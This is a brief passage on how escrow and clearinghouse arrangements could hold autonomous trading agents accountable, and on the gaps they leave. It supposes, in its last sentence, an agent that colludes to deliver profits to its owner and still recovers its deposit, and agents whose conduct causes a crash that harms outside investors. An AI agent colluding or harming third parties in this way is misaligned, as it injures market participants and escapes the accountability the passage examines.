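Escrow also needs someone to decide whether the agent failed. That is fairly easy if the agent was supposed to deliver a product. In trading, the size of a loss doesn't show whether the agent failed, because a careful agent can lose money and a reckless one can make it. A clearinghouse avoids this question because it only has to establish whether a member paid on time.

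Either system compensates only the people an agent deals with. An investor who sold shares during a crash that someone else's agent caused would have no claim on the escrow, and a colluding agent that delivered profits to its owner would get its full deposit back.
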